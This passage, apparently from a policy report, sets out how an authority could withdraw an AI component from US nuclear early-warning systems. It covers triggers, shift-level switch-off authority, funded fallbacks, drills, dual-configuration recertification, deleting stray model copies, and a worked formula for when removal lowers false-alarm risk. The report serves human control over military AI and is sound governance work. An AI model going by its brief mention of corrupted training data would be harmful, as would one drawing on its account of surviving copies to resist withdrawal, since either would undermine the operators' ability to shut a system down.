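| 3. Keep a fallback certified and funded | Its money goes to newer systems | Approvals expire and posts stay vacant |
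| 4. List the dependent systems | Users connect without telling anyone | A drill breaks something that is not on the list |
| 5. Rehearse switching off | Drills happen only on quiet days that crews know about | No drill has ever covered a busy shift |
| 6. Run old and new side by side | Both rely on the same faulty part, or nobody studies their disagreements | They fail together, or unexplained disagreements pile up |
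| 7. Recertify | There are too few reviewers | Officials keep renewing temporary approvals |
| 8. Confirm that no copy remains in service | Backups or other commands keep the model | A restored backup brings it back |

### Preparing the order

A trigger should be something people can observe. "More than one serious false alarm in 50 years" would be a poor trigger, because engineers would replace a component long before its record could show whether it met the limit. An authority could instead act if a new version misses a recorded launch that the previous version caught, or if crews' results without the component fall below an agreed level. Missing evidence can also be a trigger, because nobody can vouch for a model's safety if auditors cannot find out which version is running.

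Without agreed triggers for withdrawal, leaders may leave a doubtful component running. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a table-top exercise from a study for the State Department, in which technical and policy specialists had several AI tools available during an imaginary crisis. The players were wary of many of the tools but still willing to leave them on, partly to measure their accuracy during the crisis. Some would test the tools but not use them. An exercise cannot show what real commanders would do, but it would be dangerous to wait until a nuclear crisis to find out whether a component works.

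Someone at or near crew level should have the authority to switch off a component. SI 534-16 already lets theatre units switch off faulty reporting channels. A similar rule could let a shift commander switch off an AI component at once, while only a senior officer outside the programme could allow it back into service. Crews might sometimes switch off a component that is working properly, so they would have to report each shutdown, as they do other outages.

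The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. This protects early warning from commercial disputes, but a supplier who is the first to notice a dangerous error must then persuade the government to act. The contract could require the supplier to report such errors immediately to a named duty officer.

Exemptions need an expiry date, or the most dependent units could keep a component indefinitely. One possible model is the same memorandum's rules for ending contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions for at most one year, and their heads must report each one in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

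### Keeping a way back

At the February 2026 roundtable, participants told the Federation of American Scientists that redundant systems should be in place wherever AI might increase nuclear risk. If such a fallback has its own budget line, officials can cut it while keeping the AI component. They would find this harder if the rules approved the component only while its fallback works.

Budget disputes could still delay a fallback that needs new money. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports a growing risk that Congress will fund the Pentagon through a full-year continuing resolution. Such resolutions mostly extend the previous year's spending and restrict new programmes.

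An older version of the same model may be an adequate fallback if an update caused the fault, but not if both versions learned from corrupted data. Players in the exercise suggested returning to the last trusted dataset after a suspected attack, but they were unsure whether this was technically possible. To do this, an authority would at least need dated copies of its data.

A recent rule may help with the list of dependent systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026, software teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. If a model turned out to insert errors into code, the record would show which programs to inspect, though it would not include informal uses.

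Drills should include switching the component off as well as working shifts manually. The crew would time how long its output took to disappear from every display, and technicians would note what else stopped working. The first drills could be held in a test centre, so that any hidden dependency is found there and not on the live system.

Under SI 534-16, two of the infrared satellites' ground stations can already process data and release reports at the same time, but only one is "prime". Hayes notes that this is common during scheduled transfers. For a withdrawal, the prime station could work without the component while the backup station kept it running with its output hidden. A supervisor could then check whether the crew had missed anything the component caught. A few months might bring too few real launches for a fair comparison, so engineers would also need to run both systems on recorded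 launches.

Recertification will be faster if the authority approves two configurations from the start, one with the component and one without. It would have to test both after each major update, along with the programs that use the component's output. This would raise the cost of every update, but crews could then withdraw the component by switching to the configuration without it, which would already be approved.

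Deleting every copy may be the hardest step to verify. The Pentagon's September instruction requires its organisations to share the code they develop for reuse across the department, and the White House memorandum orders AI model exchanges that agencies can reach from several networks. Both could save money but would spread copies. Technicians could search for the model's hash, but they would miss retrained versions unless they had a record of every model derived from the original. Investigators should keep one sealed copy offline in case they need to run it again to find out what went wrong.

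### Five ways to respond to a fault

Switching the component off stops its errors at once. It is the best response if the fallback is ready, or if the errors are bad enough that even a weak fallback would be safer.

Freezing updates helps when a supplier's changes caused the fault. Crews can return to the last approved version and keep it until engineers understand what went wrong. But if that version has the same fault, freezing only preserves it. A frozen model also gets no security fixes and may become less accurate as other states introduce new missiles.

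Demoting the component to background advice means crews make their own assessment before consulting the software. This keeps some of the software's benefits, but under time pressure crews may go back to reading its answer first. Demotion also rules out any filter that hides tracks.

An authority could allow the component only in peacetime, when conditions are closest to those in which engineers tested it. Crews would then lose its help in a crisis, when they had the most work and perhaps little recent practice without it. Someone would also have to decide when peacetime had ended. The authority would need to rehearse the withdrawal often and carry it out early, before commanders became reluctant to change anything.

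Replacing the component with another product keeps the task automated and may correct a supplier's mistake, but it usually takes the longest. An authority can combine these responses, for example by demoting a component immediately while engineers prepare its replacement.

### When removal reduces the risk

Removing an unsafe component can temporarily make warning worse. Suppose a component adds 0.02 serious false alarms (ones that reach the president) a year, or one every 50 years. If the authority removes it, warning will be weaker for nine months while crews retrain and engineers repair other systems. During that time, the weaker system adds false alarms at a rate of 0.03 a year, or 0.0225 in total (0.03 × 0.75).

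Leaving the component in place would add 0.0225 false alarms in 1.125 years (0.0225 ÷ 0.02). Removal therefore leads to fewer false alarms overall if the component would otherwise stay for more than about 14 months. If dependence lengthens the gap to three years, the weaker system adds 0.09 false alarms, and the threshold rises to 4.5 years. An official with a four-year term could then correctly conclude that removal would increase the risk during that term.

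In general, removal pays if the component would otherwise stay longer than

*g* × *w* / *c*

where *g* is the length of the gap, *w* is the yearly rate of false alarms that the weaker system adds, and *c* is the rate that the component adds. The formula applies when *w* is larger than *c*. If the component added 0.04 a year, switching it off would reduce the risk from the first day.

Planning can improve both *g* and *w*. Having fewer dependent systems shortens the gap, and a practised crew makes fewer errors during it. If preparation cut the gap from nine months to one, the threshold would fall from about 14 months to six weeks.

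The authority could also leave the component on while it prepared the fallback. If that took nine months, the component would add 0.015 false alarms (0.02 × 0.75), fewer than the 0.0225 from switching it off immediately. The work could overrun by four and a half months before waiting became the worse choice. But replacements for old warning computers ran years late, so if the authority waits, it should set a date for switching the component off even if the fallback is not ready.

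The same calculation applies to missed attacks. Suppose the component causes warning crews to miss 1 percent of attacks that they would otherwise detect, and the weaker system used during the nine-month gap causes them to miss 4 percent. Removing the component then lowers the chance of missing an attack only if it would otherwise stay for more than three years (0.75 × 4 ÷ 1). If it would otherwise stay for two years, removing it would reduce false alarms but increase the chance of missing an attack.

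To weigh fewer false alarms against more missed attacks, the authority needs to estimate how likely an attack is. If the chance is one in 1,000 a year, removing the component would on average prevent 0.0175 serious false alarms and add 0.00001 missed attacks over the two years. Keeping it would make sense only if a missed attack were at least 1,750 times as bad as a serious false alarm. If a crisis made an attack 100 times as likely, that figure would fall to 17.5, so calm periods are the best time to withdraw the component.

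Nobody could measure these rates precisely. By the rule of three, it would take 150 years without a false alarm to show that a component adds fewer than 0.02 false alarms a year. If the true rate were 0.01, the threshold would rise from 14 months to 27. An authority should therefore check whether its decision changes across a range of estimates.

### What existing rules require

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Under one of them, "governable", it should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The principle covers the Pentagon's AI generally, so it should apply to a missile-warning classifier, but it does not require a fallback or a time limit for withdrawal.

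No public order appears to have cancelled the principle, although its influence is uncertain. Liang reports that Hegseth's January 2026 order to let the military put AI to "any lawful use" implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints. In October, GAO published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the 10 projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment. A 2021 memo on responsible AI encourages such monitoring but is not binding. The division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but an authority that does not monitor a component is unlikely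 to notice when a trigger for withdrawal occurs.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate their functions. But the directive covers functions in weapon systems, which probably excludes warning software.

The 2023 directive appears to remain in force, since its update is overdue. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July and argued for tighter definitions because "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had already written to Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a rapid revision shortened testing or restricted operators' judgement.

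The June memorandum itself covers NC3, because it applies to all AI in the "national security enterprise". It requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Switching a system off would meet this requirement, but a software patch might too. The governance policy that the memorandum ordered should also match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules require a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that performs inadequately. If the new policy includes the same requirement, it could fill much of the gap.

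The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, comes closest to describing a full withdrawal. It calls for clear responsibility for deactivating systems that do not perform as intended, and for procedures to retire AI without increasing risk. Such an increase would include the weaker warning in the nine-month example. But the framework is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists draws on it in proposing a risk framework for NC3, but the proposal concentrates on assessing AI before use and does not explain how to remove it.

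The Senate committee's draft defence act for 2027 would turn some of this into law. Liang reports that it would require methods for intervention or termination and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It would also have the Pentagon study how AI affects essential military skills. The draft addresses autonomous weapons and military AI, but the rules focus on "the use of force", so Congress would need to specify whether they cover warning software. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

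### Reassuring a rival without inspections

A government might delay a withdrawal for fear that a rival would learn the government's early warning was weaker, as it would be during the nine-month gap in the example. But the government need not announce the withdrawal, and the rival has reason to welcome it, since a launch caused by a false alarm would probably be aimed at the rival.

Making the withdrawal conditional on a rival doing the same would be much harder, because neither side would let the other inspect its warning software. Even an inspection of one computer could not show what was running on another. Participants in the study by Wehsener and colleagues suggested zero-knowledge methods, which can prove that a program has a certain property without revealing the program. Such a proof might show that a model had passed a test, but the state could use a different model in service.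 But a state that removes an unsafe component reduces its own false alarms whether or not its rival does the same.

Launch notification does not require inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches and to specify the launch and impact areas. The agreement does not depend on New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons that expired in February 2026. Advance notice could help crews explain a launch quickly when they are working without a component. They would still have to check the missile's path, because an attacker could send a false notice.

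Launch notices also have to reach radar crews. In January 1995, Norway told Russia about a scientific rocket launch, but the crews did not get the notice and reported a possible missile. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the alarm ended. Notices do little about missiles fired in regional wars, which are usually launched unannounced.

Crisis lines let leaders ask each other about an ambiguous event. A president with about seven minutes to decide might not get a useful answer, and an attacker would have reason to lie. The lines may be more helpful after an accident, if someone uses them. India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and did not publicly acknowledge it for two days, even though the two militaries had a hotline.

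Wehsener and colleagues also list joint data centres, where officials from rival states could compare warning information. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open one in Moscow, but it never opened. Such a centre might help one side recognise an error while its own system was weakened, if it trusted the other side's data.

Exchanging procedures would be slower but could reduce misunderstandings before a crisis. Hayes notes that many terms in SI 534-16 are unique to Strategic Command and unknown to America's adversaries. States could explain how they cancel a false report, or share lessons from old failures, without disclosing detection limits. Players in the exercise worried that sharing test methods might help an adversary improve its systems, but they also recognised that making the adversary's warning system more reliable would make nuclear war less likely.

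One of the least demanding measures Wehsener and colleagues propose is for governments to acknowledge that AI systems can break and that nobody should treat them as permanently reliable. A government that had already said this would find it easier to present a withdrawal as ordinary maintenance.
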